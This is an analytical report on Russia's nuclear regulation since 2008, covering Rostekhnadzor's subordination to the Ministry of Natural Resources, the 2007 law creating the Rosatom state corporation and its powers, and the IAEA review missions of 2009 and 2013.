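Dmitry Medvedev became president in May 2008 and reorganised the government within days. His decree 724 of 12 May placed Rostekhnadzor, which the government had led directly, under the Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology, along with other environmental bodies. The decree also allowed ministers to give binding instructions to the services under them. A minister could suspend or cancel a service's decisions unless federal law provided another way of cancelling them.

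The details followed on 29 May in government decree 404, which Putin signed as prime minister. The decree repealed the clause that named Rostekhnadzor as regulator under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It also replaced the opening of Rostekhnadzor's statute, deleting the words that had made it the state regulator of safety in the use of atomic energy. The new text described Rostekhnadzor as a body with functions of "control and supervision".

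Rostekhnadzor lost its powers to issue rules and propose laws. The ministry now wrote the federal nuclear safety rules and decided which documents a licence applicant had to submit and how experts should review them. The minister approved Rostekhnadzor's annual plan and appointed its deputy heads and regional chiefs from candidates its head proposed.

| | Nuclear service, April 2004 | Rostekhnadzor, July 2004 | Rostekhnadzor, May 2008 |
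|---|---|---|---|
| Superior authority | Ministry of Industry and Energy | Government | Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology |
| Who issued nuclear safety rules | The ministry | Rostekhnadzor | The ministry |
| Named as regulator under the Convention on Nuclear Safety | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum posts at headquarters | 155 | 405 | 282 |
| Maximum posts in the regions | 1,214 | 12,714 | 11,684 |

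Headquarters lost 123 posts, or 30 per cent, mostly through a transfer. The government used the money from 108 of them to pay for 93 new posts at the ministry. The other 15 went to the ministry's environmental inspectorate, as did all 1,030 of the regional posts. The decree does not show how many of these posts were nuclear, but many probably were not, because the ministry was taking over rule-writing and the inspectorate much of the environmental work.

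The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the Russian Federation* (2009), a review by foreign regulators at Russia's request, presents the new structure as part of carrying out the state nuclear safety policy that Putin issued in December 2003, which called for a stronger regulator. A more convincing explanation is that Medvedev was collecting environmental bodies under one ministry, and Rostekhnadzor had been partly an environmental body since 2004. A separate Gosatomnadzor would have been a much stranger fit for a ministry of forests, water and minerals, so the 2004 merger probably made the 2008 demotion easier.

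### The American embassy's report

On 16 September 2008 the US embassy in Moscow sent Washington a long cable about Rostekhnadzor. WikiLeaks later obtained it, and the New Zealand news site Scoop published it as *Russia's Nuclear Regulator Stripped of Independence* (2008).

According to the embassy, Rostekhnadzor had formally dismissed about 12 of its nuclear supervision staff in Moscow at the end of August. That left 72 people to oversee 31 reactors, compared with 150 in 2001. Many of those who left had been trained in enforcement by the IAEA. Rostekhnadzor had also closed its international department and handed the work to the ministry's international department, which had no nuclear experience. Rostekhnadzor officials expected more cuts while Rosatom, by then a state corporation, was pressing to build more power plants.

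In late June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Kislyak wrote in a memo to Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov that Russia had "no established independent governmental body to regulate safety in the nuclear area". He said this contradicted Russia's commitments under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and a related treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste. Lavrov wrote on the memo that he agreed and would raise the matter at government level. The embassy had seen no sign that the foreign ministry did so.

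A leaked cable is a useful source because diplomats write it to inform their own government and do not expect the public to read it, so they have less reason to write for effect. They can still be wrong, and they depend on whoever talks to them. Here the embassy relied heavily on unnamed people in Rostekhnadzor and the ministry. Those at Rostekhnadzor were losing colleagues and authority, and had good reason to describe the damage in strong terms. Someone showed the memo to a locally employed member of the embassy's staff, and the cable gives the key sentence in English.

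Official texts confirm the embassy's main legal points. Decrees 724 and 404 put Rostekhnadzor under the ministry, removed its designation as nuclear safety regulator and ended its rule-writing. The embassy or its contacts overstated two other points. Rostekhnadzor officials believed they had lost their enforcement mandate, but decree 404 left them in charge of inspection and did not repeal their list of nuclear licensing powers. The embassy also thought that Russia had no designated nuclear regulator on paper. The deleted words support that reading, although decree 404 added a general sentence making Rostekhnadzor responsible for carrying out treaty obligations in the areas it inspected.

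The staff figures are harder to check. The embassy's figure of 150 people in 2001 is close to the 155 posts that the government allowed the nuclear service's whole headquarters in April 2004. If the embassy also counted the whole headquarters, its figure included lawyers, accountants and managers, whose counterparts in 2008 would have worked elsewhere in Rostekhnadzor. In that case, the number of nuclear engineers may have fallen by less than the cable suggests.

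The figures also cover only Moscow, and the embassy had heard of no dismissals among inspectors at the power plants. In November 2009 the IAEA team put Rostekhnadzor's nuclear and radiation staff at about 1,500, slightly more than the 1,369 posts of April 2004. So the regulator seems to have kept its field inspectors but lost experienced people in its central office, where officials prepared licensing decisions and dealt with the ministry.

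The embassy noted that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,000 people at headquarters for 104 reactors, or roughly 19 per reactor, compared with two per reactor at the Russian regulator's headquarters in Moscow. It warned that the two systems worked differently. One difference, according to the IAEA review, was that Rostekhnadzor generally paid its technical centre, SEC NRS, to do the detailed safety reviews. A regulator that works this way can manage with a smaller headquarters, but it still needs staff who can judge the results.

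No official text confirms the Kislyak memo or the closure of the international department. The memo is plausible because its legal argument follows from what decree 404 had deleted a few weeks earlier. It is also a little surprising, because the Ministry of Natural Resources did not build or sell reactors, so Russia could make a stronger case in 2008 than in April 2004 that its regulator was separate from the industry. Its case was weaker on the other half of Article 8, which covers the regulator's authority and resources.

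### Pulikovsky's departure and the insiders' criticism

Putin accepted Pulikovsky's resignation on 5 September. According to one news report, he had left at his own request, but the embassy's sources in the ministry pointed to his stormy relationship with the minister, Yuri Trutnev. Nikolai Kutyin, one of Pulikovsky's deputies since November 2005, became acting head. The government signed his permanent appointment on 20 September and published it five days later, according to Bellona, which suspected that the government wanted to avoid an outcry.

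Kutyin was 43 and had worked in local government in St Petersburg. The embassy thought his doctorate was in law, and Bellona thought it was in technical science. Bellona called his career undistinguished, while the embassy reported that he had a strong reputation in industrial safety, but neither mentioned any nuclear experience.

By then people from the nuclear industry were publicly criticising the reorganisation, and the cable quotes two of them. One was Viktor Sidorenko, whom the embassy described as the patriarch of Russia's civil nuclear industry and who had been first deputy head of the Soviet nuclear regulator in the mid-1980s. He argued in a 3 September article that Russia could not develop nuclear energy on a large scale without an independent regulator.

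On 9 September an interviewer asked Valentin Ivanov, a former first deputy minister at Minatom, whether Rostekhnadzor, as then organised, could do its job reliably while nuclear power expanded quickly. "Categorically no!" he replied. He wanted the government to restore and strengthen the regulator, and warned of damage to nuclear energy if it did not.

Environmental groups had made similar complaints for years, but Sidorenko and Ivanov wanted more reactors. Ivanov had also helped to run the ministry that fought Gosatomnadzor over licences. They worried that nuclear power could not expand safely, or keep its reputation, with a weak regulator. In the cable's quotations, neither man pointed to a particular reactor that Rostekhnadzor had failed to check, so their criticism is better evidence about the regulatory structure than about the state of the plants.

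### The five tests in 2008

The government appointed and dismissed Rostekhnadzor's head on the minister's proposal. The IAEA team noted that only the prime minister could dismiss him, which gave him some protection from the minister. But decree 404 set no fixed term for the head, and if the embassy's sources were right, Pulikovsky lost his post after quarrelling with the minister.

The minister now submitted Rostekhnadzor's budget requests and proposed its staff limits, although Rostekhnadzor could decide how to spend what it received. Many of its experienced staff were leaving or close to retirement, and the nuclear industry paid better. But the IAEA team found that funding for independent safety reviews had improved significantly. Rostekhnadzor was paying for reviews of nuclear power plants and other highly hazardous sites from its own budget, while some other applicants still paid for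 theirs directly.

Rostekhnadzor could no longer write rules, since that power now belonged to the ministry. Its access to sites had changed less. It could still inspect civil plants and, as in 2004, had no authority over weapons work or military reactors. A law of December 2008 then threatened to limit how often it could inspect.

It is less clear whether Rostekhnadzor could still stop work. The IAEA team was satisfied that the regulator made its decisions independently and that only a court could overturn them. Yet decree 724 allowed the minister to suspend or cancel a service's decisions unless federal law provided otherwise, and the team did not say which law protected Rostekhnadzor. In September 2008 the embassy's contacts said that the ministry had not interfered so far and that they had not yet tested the limits of their own authority.

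## What powers did the 2007 law give Rosatom?

Rosatom gained rank and rule-making powers about six months before Rostekhnadzor lost them. Federal Law 317-FZ of 1 December 2007 turned the Rosatom agency into a state corporation that owns the civil nuclear industry, runs the weapons complex and holds government powers, including some over safety. The law did not give Rosatom the right to license civil reactors, although several summaries suggest that it did.

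Kudrik (2007) credits the corporation's design to Sergei Kiriyenko, a former prime minister who had run the agency since late 2005. According to a news agency report carried by Bellona (2007), the bill began with an instruction from the president. It met almost no resistance in parliament. The Duma adopted it on 13 November, and the upper house approved it ten days later by 134 votes to one, according to *Russian Federal Council approves Rosatom bill* from the industry news service World Nuclear News.

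### A corporation with its own law

A Russian state corporation is a non-profit body created by its own federal law, which also sets its purposes and powers. Rosatom may earn money only where this serves the purposes listed in Law 317-FZ, and it must spend any profit on them. Article 3 exempts it from the bankruptcy law. Neither Rosatom nor the state is liable for the other's debts unless it has agreed to be. The government decides which Rosatom property is protected from seizure by creditors.

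A 2004 reform had divided rule-writing, inspection and the management of state property among separate Russian bodies. The state corporation form allowed Russia to reverse that reform for the nuclear industry. Rosatom does some of all three, and it also operates as a business.

Article 3 bars federal, regional and local authorities from interfering in Rosatom's pursuit of its legal purposes, except where federal laws allow it. Nuclear inspectors fall under this exception because their powers come from a federal law, the 1995 Law on the Use of Atomic Energy. An official who relied only on a ministerial order would be in a weaker position. The next clause of Article 3 confirms that state bodies supervise Rosatom as legislation provides.

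A companion act, Law 318-FZ, added Rosatom to the laws on treaties, defence procurement and export control, and to the 1995 law. It also amended the Criminal Code so that people who work for state corporations count as officials for the offence of abuse of office. Rosatom's managers therefore took on some of the legal liabilities of public servants along with the powers.

### Appointments and audit

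The President appoints and dismisses Rosatom's director general on the prime minister's proposal, and Article 26 sets no fixed term. The director general is not a minister, but the law entitles him to attend government meetings. Under the 2008 arrangements, Rostekhnadzor's head had no such right and reported to the Minister of Natural Resources, so the regulator was further from the top of government than the corporation it inspected.

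A supervisory board of nine sits above the director general. Eight members represent the President and the government, and the director general has the ninth seat. The President appoints the members and picks the chairman, who cannot be the director general. The other eight members serve part-time and may also hold government posts. The board must meet at least once every three months. It approves the financial plan, the use of profits and large transactions, and it appoints the full-time management board from the director general's nominees.

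The government also has a say in Rosatom's plans and money. It approves the corporation's long-term programme, its defence orders and the rules under which it deals with other state bodies, and it receives the annual report. Nikitin (2007), who chaired Bellona's St Petersburg office, wrote that the corporation "does not answer to the cabinet". This is true only of day-to-day management, since no minister can instruct the director general.

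Several bodies audit Rosatom. The supervisory board appoints the members of an audit commission, which examines spending and the use of property, for five-year terms. Members cannot hold management posts, but the board can reappoint them without limit. An internal audit unit, whose head the director general appoints, reports on Rosatom's organisations. The board also chooses an outside auditing firm by competition. The Accounts Chamber, Russia's state audit office, can examine Rosatom too, and it is the only auditor not chosen by the board or led by someone the director general appoints.

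These audits are financial and do not require anyone to judge whether a reactor is safe, so an auditor could approve the accounts of a plant whose safety case was out of date. The board also decides how much of the annual report to publish.

### Property and money

The law made Rosatom the owner of the property that the state contributed. The government first had to hand over the shares in Atomenergoprom, the holding company for civil nuclear power, within 30 days of Rosatom's registration. Buildings, state enterprises and research institutes were to follow over up to three years, from lists that the President and the government approved. Nuclear materials that only the state may own stayed in federal ownership, and Rosatom manages the national stock of them. The government can also require Rosatom to get its consent before selling listed property.

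Under the law, a state enterprise's licences passed to Rosatom along with its property. Rosatom had ten days after taking over an enterprise to apply for the licences in its own name, and the licensing body then had to reissue them within 14 days. This was a reasonable shortcut because the site, equipment and staff would normally have stayed the same, but it relied on the assumption that a change of owner had no effect on safety.

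Rosatom funds its long-term programme from its own income, federal subsidies, payments for defence work, further contributions of state money and four reserve funds. Companies that run hazardous nuclear sites pay into these reserve funds. The first pays for safety and emergency teams, the second for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, the third for decommissioning and spent fuel, and the fourth for modernisation and new investment. The decommissioning money is held in a separate account at the central bank.

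Setting money aside for old reactors was a clear improvement on the years around 2000, when Minatom was short of money even for upgrades. Nikitin agreed that creating the funds was the right decision but expected them to stay empty for 10 to 15 years. He also doubted that anyone knew how long it would take to save enough to dismantle a single power plant. The nine-member supervisory board decides how Rosatom uses all four funds, so the same people weigh the cost of closing old plants against the appeal of building new ones.

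### From Atomenergoprom to the Arctic

Nikitin described Rosatom as a corporation of about 130 enterprises in three branches. The first, Atomenergoprom, held the profitable civil businesses, including the fuel maker TVEL and Rosenergoatom, which ran all ten of Russia's nuclear power plants. The second was the weapons complex, in which Nikitin included the Mayak reprocessing plant. The third combined basic science with "nuclear and radiation safety", which in practice meant cleaning up old sites. It included SevRAO and DalRAO, which dealt with the submarine fleet's waste in the north-west and the Far East.

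Nikitin objected that this let Atomenergoprom start "with a clean slate" and the state's best nuclear assets, while Russian and foreign taxpayers paid for the waste. He was right about who would pay, but much of the waste came from Soviet weapons work, and there was no stronger case for charging electricity customers. A separate budget may also have protected the clean-up from managers who would have preferred to spend the money on reactors.

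Rosatom owns the Novovoronezh civil nuclear plant, and a subsidiary of Rosenergoatom operates it, according to an IAEA account of a safety mission in January 2025. The plant has seven reactors, three of which have closed permanently.

Rosatom has since moved well beyond power plants and weapons. In November 2010, Law 305-FZ added the operators of the nuclear fleet, which includes Russia's nuclear icebreakers, to the organisations the corporation exists to develop. A later government bill proposed amending Law 317-FZ and the merchant shipping code to deal with the Northern Sea Route, the shipping lane along Russia's Arctic coast. At a ceremony for a new icebreaker in late 2025, Rosatom's director general, Alexey Likhachev, told President Putin that he had set the corporation "a new goal" to create a Trans-Arctic Transport Corridor that would include the route, according to Rosatom (2025),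 the corporation's own newsletter.

Rosatom's total and foreign revenue also rose in the financial reports it published between 2022 and 2024, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW. Most of Russia's energy sector did not grow steadily over this period. In its 2024 report, Rosatom attributed part of the growth to building reactors abroad. Bellona (2026) fairly describes the corporation, which sells reactors, maintains warheads and escorts cargo ships, as being "at the intersection of technology, state policy, and geopolitical influence".

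### Rosatom's government powers

Article 15 lists 35 kinds of business that Rosatom may conduct, from selling electricity to running satellite communications. Other articles give Rosatom its public powers, several of which apply to its own companies.

Under Article 8, Rosatom can issue rules on subjects that include the accounting of nuclear material, the procedure for approving shipments and the guarding of nuclear sites. These rules bind federal bodies, including Rostekhnadzor, as well as regional governments, companies and private citizens. On these subjects, the regulator must therefore follow rules written by the corporation it inspects. Rosatom must register and publish its rules as a ministry would, and anyone affected can challenge them in court. Rosatom can also submit draft laws to the President and the government. Decree 404 took rule-writing and the right to propose laws away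 from Rostekhnadzor in May 2008, but Rosatom kept both powers.

Rosatom has a smaller role in the main safety rules for reactors. Under Article 10, it helps develop the federal rules and takes part in their formal approval, but it does not issue them. Minatom had a similar role under its 1997 statute. Involving the industry is practical because its engineers know how a proposed rule would affect a working plant. But an objection about cost can delay a rule, and Article 10 has no provision for what happens if Rosatom withholds its agreement.

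Rosatom also holds powers of "state control" over parts of its own business. It monitors radiation around its sites on the state's behalf and checks whether its organisations are carrying out measures to prevent accidents. An owner should do both anyway, and calling the work state control gives it official standing without involving anyone from outside the company.

Article 7 lets Rosatom license the use of nuclear materials in defence work. This covers developing, making, testing, moving, storing and scrapping nuclear weapons and military reactors, except where the Defence Ministry's own organisations do the work. The government had already given Minatom the right to license military-related nuclear work in June 2000, so the 2007 law partly restored an earlier arrangement and put it in federal law. Nikitin, however, saw the licensing right as a large new power taken from the Defence Ministry.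 Rosatom is also the sole contractor for defence orders in its field, and the government can make it the customer too, so one corporation may place an order within the weapons complex, fill it and license the work.

Finally, Articles 9 and 27 allow Rosatom's director general to classify information as a state secret and to approve the list of what should be secret, while Article 7 requires Rosatom to help inform the public about nuclear safety. Rosatom needs some power of secrecy because it makes warheads. But the same director general is responsible for the civil plants, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether he is withholding a document to protect a weapon design or to avoid embarrassment.

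The table below shows who does what. Rosatom's column lists its functions under the law as parliament passed it in 2007, and the other two columns draw mainly on the IAEA's 2009 and 2013 reviews.

| Function | Rosatom | Rostekhnadzor | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Issues rules on material accounting, shipment approvals and site security; helps to draft reactor safety rules | Issues nuclear safety rules, except under the 2008 arrangements | Ministry of Natural Resources issued safety rules under the 2008 arrangements |
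| Licensing civil reactors | Decides whether a company is fit to be an operator | Reviews the application and grants or refuses the licence | Federal medical agency (FMBA) supplies a required health certificate |
| Approving transport | Certifies shipments and certain package designs; checks transport safety | Helps to revise national transport safety rules | Several other authorities share regulation |
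| Inspecting civil sites | Inspects its own organisations as their manager | Carries out state nuclear safety inspections | FMBA covers workers' radiation safety; the emergencies ministry covers fire |
| Emergency response | Runs a rescue service and writes emergency rules for nuclear sites | Evaluates emergency exercises | Emergencies ministry |
| Radioactive waste | Handles waste and keeps the state accounts of it | Regulates waste facilities | FMBA covers radiation safety of workers and nearby residents |
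| Military sites | Licenses defence work outside the Defence Ministry | No authority over weapons or military reactors | Defence Ministry oversees its own sites |

Rosatom and Rostekhnadzor are easiest to confuse on inspection, because both have inspectors. Rosatom's inspectors can report a problem to the managers who own the plant. Rostekhnadzor's inspectors can issue orders under the 1995 law. In the Russian Federation's consolidated text of September 2022, a report from a citizen or journalist can be grounds for an unplanned inspection. The rules have since changed, and a new law limits an inspection to ten working days, according to Business Magazine's *The Federation Council approved the law on state supervision in the field* (2025).

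### Who licenses a civil reactor

Article 7 limits Rosatom's licensing powers to defence work. Rostekhnadzor has handled civil licensing throughout, including for nuclear power plants, although people often describe Rosatom as licensing its own plants. Government decree 280 of March 2013, which set rules for licensing nuclear activities, requires Rostekhnadzor to carry out this licensing within its own staff limits.

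Readers of short accounts of the law can easily make this mistake. Ecolex's *Federal Law No. 317-FZ on the State Atomic Energy Corporation Rosatom* (2007), an entry in a database of environmental law, lists "licensing" among Rosatom's powers without mentioning defence. Kudrik wrote that the corporation would be responsible for the nuclear industry's licensing and control bodies. World Nuclear News' *Putin ratifies law on formation of Rosatom* reported that it would control "nuclear safety and radiation authorities". That phrase probably misdescribes the third branch, whose enterprises worked on nuclear and radiation safety but did not regulate anyone.

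Before an application reaches the regulator, Rosatom decides whether the organisation is fit to operate a nuclear installation, as Minatom did under decree 865 of 1997. Rosatom can therefore prevent a company from becoming an operator even if its engineering is good, but it cannot use this power to approve a reactor that Rostekhnadzor has refused.

In February 2026 Rostekhnadzor issued a ten-year operating licence for unit 2 of the Zaporizhzhia plant, a Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation. It had licensed unit 1 two months earlier, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2026). Rostekhnadzor's head, Alexander Trembitsky, attended the ceremony at Rosatom with Likhachev. The regulator signed the licence, so the legal division of roles held, but holding the ceremony at Rosatom suggests that neither side was worried about looking too close to the other.

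### The IAEA's objection and the promised repeal

The IAEA team that reviewed Russia's regulatory system in November 2009 objected that Articles 23 and 45 of the 1995 law and Articles 2, 4 and 8 of Law 317-FZ listed Rosatom as a safety regulator, even though it had "a significant role in promotion and utilization of nuclear energy". The team was criticizing the wording of the laws and did not accuse Rosatom of licensing civil reactors. Russian officials replied that an amendment to remove these articles was already in progress.

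The most important provision, Article 23, defines state regulation of nuclear safety as the work of federal bodies "and the State Atomic Energy Corporation 'Rosatom'". It lists that work as making rules, issuing licences, supervising safety and carrying out inspections. Law 318-FZ added Rosatom's name to the article in December 2007. Article 45 recognises transport permits that Rosatom issues to foreign carriers. The three articles of Law 317-FZ define Rosatom as a rule-making body, make rule-making one of its purposes and set out the rules it can issue.

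The team also found that six authorities shared the regulation of radioactive transport and that one of them, Rosatom, was also an operator. This is an obvious conflict of interest, because Rosatom's companies make fuel, ship it to power plants and collect it when it is spent. If a package design has a fault, Rosatom has to decide whether to withhold the certificate and delay its own deliveries. Minatom had held the same role, and Law 317-FZ transferred that role to a much larger commercial group.

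Russia did not keep its promise on Article 23. In November 2013 a second IAEA team checked Russia's progress. IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Russian Federation* (2013) praised "very considerable improvements" in the law and closed the recommendation on legislation, partly because the team was confident that Russia would finish the work. Its list of key amendments to the 1995 law does not include the removal of Rosatom. The report describes Rostekhnadzor as independent of other federal executive authorities. This is true, but it does not cover independence from Rosatom, which is a state corporation and not a federal executive authority.

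Parliament amended Article 23 twice in 2011, and the text in force in July 2013 still named Rosatom. Parliament amended the article again in April 2016, and the 2022 text still names Rosatom, so its inclusion is unlikely to be an oversight.

Parliament had also been adding to Rosatom's safety functions. The 2010 law that brought the nuclear fleet into Rosatom widened the corporation's purposes by amending Article 4, one of the articles the IAEA had questioned. According to Ecolex's *Federal Law No. 305-FZ amending Federal Law No. 317-FZ* (2010), the law also gave Rosatom a duty of control "with a view of ensuring nuclear, radiation, technical and fire safety", presumably on the ships and at their bases.

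Article 24 of the 1995 law, as it stood in 2022, reserved safety regulation for federal executive bodies independent of the industry, a condition that Rosatom could not meet. Article 23 therefore did not let Rosatom regulate a power plant. It did give Rosatom's transport certificates and defence licences a legal basis in the main nuclear law, which may be why parliament did not change the article's wording.

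Most of these powers, including those over weapons work and shipments on public railways, also fall outside the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Russia can therefore argue that it meets Article 8 of the treaty as long as Rostekhnadzor licenses the plants. The argument is weaker under the IAEA's broader safety standards, which cover transport.

Article 10 of Law 317-FZ lets Rosatom issue transport certificates, and Article 7 lets it license defence work. The IAEA team listed neither article, so deleting the ones it did list would still have left Rosatom approving its own shipments, unless parliament also gave that job to another body.

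### The arguments of 2007

The corporation's supporters argued that the agency it replaced had been weak. World Nuclear News wrote that the agency's "relatively low status in the political system" had handicapped it. Nikitin, who disliked the new law, agreed that the agency's status was low and compared its rank to that of the bodies for tourism and sport. Many of Minatom's former organisations had meanwhile become joint-stock companies, state enterprises or regional bodies, so no single owner could plan for them all.

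Article 4 of Law 317-FZ makes "unity of management" across the power and weapons industries one of Rosatom's aims, alongside safety. There is a serious safety argument for a single chain of responsibility. If a reactor depends on a fuel factory, a design institute and a repair company with different owners, each can blame the others for a fault. A common owner can order all of them to fix it and has no one else to blame. But that owner can also order all of them to keep quiet, so the argument holds only if someone outside the chain can see what is going on.

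Finance was the more immediate reason. Reactors take years to build, longer than a yearly budget covers, and Rosatom had promised ten new ones. Under the law, the corporation follows a long-term programme and a financial plan of at least three years, and it can receive state guarantees. World Nuclear News expected that Rosatom could coordinate planning and funding much better by holding the shares of Atomenergoprom and the state enterprises.

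Kiriyenko wanted "a normal market" in Russia, with as many participants as possible, and expected Rosatom to be "just one of the players" abroad. The law did more to make Rosatom a competitor abroad than to create a market at home. Rosatom owned every nuclear power plant in the country and became the sole supplier of nuclear defence work, so Nikitin had good reason to call it a domestic monopoly. Abroad, it would compete with Westinghouse, Areva and General Electric by offering reactors, fuel and the backing of the Russian state. The revenue growth that OSW found suggests that this has worked commercially. But Rosatom's strength as an exporter still depends partly on the state budget, and OSW expects Russia's offer to become much less attractive if the government is less willing to finance projects overseas.

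The critics Kudrik and Nikitin compared Rosatom with Minsredmash, the Soviet Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Kudrik wrote that Kiriyenko had modelled Rosatom on the ministry, which Kudrik called "a state within a state". According to Nikitin, Kiriyenko had announced on his first day that his team would restore the ministry's glory. Nikitin thought Kiriyenko had gone further and created "an even more powerful structure".

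The comparison is fair in that both bodies combined bombs and power stations under one head, dealt directly with the country's leaders and could keep much of their work secret. It is weaker on supervision, because Minsredmash helped to supervise the plants it built, whereas Rosatom needs a licence from a separate body for each civil reactor. Rosatom must also publish its rules and defend them in court if someone sues. But unlike Minsredmash, Rosatom owns what it manages, and Nikitin feared that it would use this to sell the industry to private owners.

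That fear has not come true so far. In 2025, Rosatom was still a state corporation and still owned the Novovoronezh plant. Nikitin's other main warning was that the new division of oversight would not improve safety and that secrecy would make public control harder. Parliament, which had just passed the law almost unanimously, gave that warning little attention.

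## How far has the regulator recovered since 2010?

Rostekhnadzor recovered much of its legal standing within about five years of its demotion in 2008. In 2010 it left the Ministry of Natural Resources and Ecology and regained the power to issue nuclear safety rules. By 2013 it was no longer subject to a law that could have limited its inspections. But its staff still earned less than people in the nuclear industry, and licence applicants were paying for the reviews of their own safety cases.

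Most of the evidence comes from IAEA review missions to Russia in 2009 and 2013. A third mission ended on 6 November 2026.

### How an IRRS mission works

The IAEA calls these reviews the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A team made up mostly of regulators from other countries compares the host country's laws and its regulator's work with the IAEA's safety standards. The team's report makes recommendations and suggestions and notes good practices that other countries could adopt (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*).

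IAEA and Russian officials met in Moscow in November 2008 to agree on the subjects the 2009 mission would cover. From January 2009 the ministry and Rostekhnadzor assessed their own work using an IAEA questionnaire, and in September they sent the IAEA the results and a draft plan for dealing with the weaknesses they had found. From 16 to 27 November the team interviewed officials in Russia, watched Rostekhnadzor's inspectors at work, and visited sites including the Kalinin nuclear power plant and the Mayak reprocessing plant.

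The team depends a good deal on the host's candour, because the host supplies most of the documents. The IAEA reported that Russia's self-assessment had already identified important needs for improvement, so it seems to have been fairly frank.

A government must request a review mission and helps set its scope. The 2009 review left out emergency planning. It did not look closely at the rules for old radioactive waste sites, because Russia was about to pass a new law on waste. It also reached no specific conclusions about the emergencies ministry or the two health bodies that shared nuclear regulation with Rostekhnadzor and the ministry under review. The mission excluded nuclear weapons and military reactors because neither body under review had authority over them. The team visited Mayak, which belongs to the weapons complex, but could review only the work that Rostekhnadzor regulated there.

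The IAEA cannot make a country follow a mission's recommendations. Missions assess the regulator and the law, so a good report does not show that any particular reactor is safe. Both published reports on Russia say that the number of recommendations or good practices should not be used to measure the regulator's quality.

### What the team found in 2009

Jukka Laaksonen, the head of Finland's nuclear regulator, led the team of 22 experts. Eighteen of them were senior regulators from 15 countries, including the United States, China and Ukraine, and four worked for the IAEA.

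They found a comprehensive regulatory system and "very significant progress" since Chernobyl. Rostekhnadzor used IAEA standards extensively in writing its rules. It had an internal council that periodically certified its supervisors and managers, and it assessed the competence of managers at nuclear power plants.

About 1,500 of Rostekhnadzor's 11,000 staff worked on nuclear and radiation safety. This figure is nationwide, so it is not comparable with the American embassy's 2008 count of 72 nuclear supervision staff in Moscow. Because it covers radiation safety, it probably includes people who inspected radioactive sources in hospitals and factories and never dealt with a reactor. Even with 1,500 such staff, Rostekhnadzor could have been short of people able to judge a difficult licence application.

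The IAEA team worried about this kind of shortage because experienced staff were leaving and the nuclear industry paid better. Russia had also started a large programme of new power plants. The team warned that overseeing construction takes a lot of a regulator's time, and that Rostekhnadzor needed more resources to do this without neglecting the existing plants.

The team was also concerned about inspectors stationed at nuclear sites and wanted Rostekhnadzor to set up a programme to keep their assessments objective and fully independent. An inspector who has worked at one plant for years knows its managers well, which helps in finding problems but can make it harder to order a shutdown.

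The team also found a gap in the supervision of radiation protection, a responsibility shared by several authorities. Under IAEA standards, an operator has to keep people's radiation doses below a legal limit and then reduce them further wherever it reasonably can. Team members watched inspections and found that supervision concentrated on the limit, with much less attention to further reductions. They attributed this to poor coordination and recommended better agreements between Rostekhnadzor and the two health bodies. They also suggested joint inspections, which would reduce the risk of two authorities giving an operator conflicting orders.

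### Law 294-FZ and its reversal

Law 294-FZ of 26 December 2008 protected companies and individual entrepreneurs from excessive state inspections. This was a reasonable aim for most businesses, but a nuclear inspector may need to see a repair that the operator has scheduled at short notice, or to return several times until a fault is fixed.

The IAEA team thought the law could impose "major restrictions" on how often and when Rostekhnadzor carried out planned safety inspections. Russian officials were already working on changes to prevent this, and the team assumed in its report that they would succeed. Its fairly favourable conclusions in 2009 therefore depended on legislation that Russia had not yet passed.

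By November 2013, according to the IAEA, Russia had "effectively removed" the restrictions on the frequency and duration of inspections. It had also introduced permanent state supervision at listed nuclear sites, where inspectors can work continuously without waiting for the next planned inspection. Gosatomnadzor had kept resident inspectors at the power plants in the 1990s, but the practice now had firmer legal support.

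Some limits on inspections have since returned. According to Business Magazine, the 2025 law on state supervision limits an inspection to ten working days. This limit should matter less at sites under permanent supervision.

### Out of the ministry

The ministry's control over Rostekhnadzor lasted about two years. In 2009 the IAEA team accepted the arrangement and said it expected the ministry to give Rostekhnadzor strong support within the government. In 2010 Rostekhnadzor left the ministry and reported directly to the government, as it had between 2004 and 2008.

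The 2013 report called this a significant change. Rostekhnadzor could again draft legal acts for the President and the government to consider, and it could put federal nuclear safety rules into force itself. If its engineers found a weakness in the rules while reviewing a safety case, the agency could now correct it, whereas under the 2008 arrangements they would have had to persuade the ministry.

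The change restored Rostekhnadzor to roughly its pre-2008 position. That position was still weaker than Gosatomnadzor's had been, because Russia did not undo the 2004 merger.

It is difficult to say how much the IAEA contributed, because several of the legal changes were under way before its team arrived, and the ministry and Rostekhnadzor had signed a joint action plan. The mission probably helped most by giving officials who already wanted a stronger regulator an outside report to cite in arguments within the government.

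### The follow-up of 2013

The second team worked in Russia from 11 to 19 November 2013, again at the government's request. Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, who had been Laaksonen's deputy in 2009, led several IAEA staff and ten senior regulators from nine countries. They visited the Novovoronezh nuclear power plant and observed an emergency exercise there.

Seven of the ten regulators had also taken part in 2009. They knew the system and could see what had changed, but they were partly judging how well Russia had followed their own advice.

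| Findings from 2009 | Total | Closed because Russia had dealt with them | Closed on progress and confidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 25 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Suggestions | 34 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

The team closed 18 of the 25 recommendations, but Russia had effectively completed the work on only ten of them. The team closed the other eight because it was satisfied with the progress so far and confident that Russia would finish. That confidence was not justified for at least one of the eight, the recommendation on legislation, because the main nuclear law still lists Rosatom as a safety regulator.

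Russia had also asked the team to look at two new subjects, emergency planning and the lessons of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The team found that Rostekhnadzor had reacted to the accident quickly and effectively, arranging new safety assessments of nuclear power plants and research reactors, including their spent-fuel pools and dry stores. The assessments did not cover other parts of the fuel cycle, such as the plants that make and reprocess fuel.

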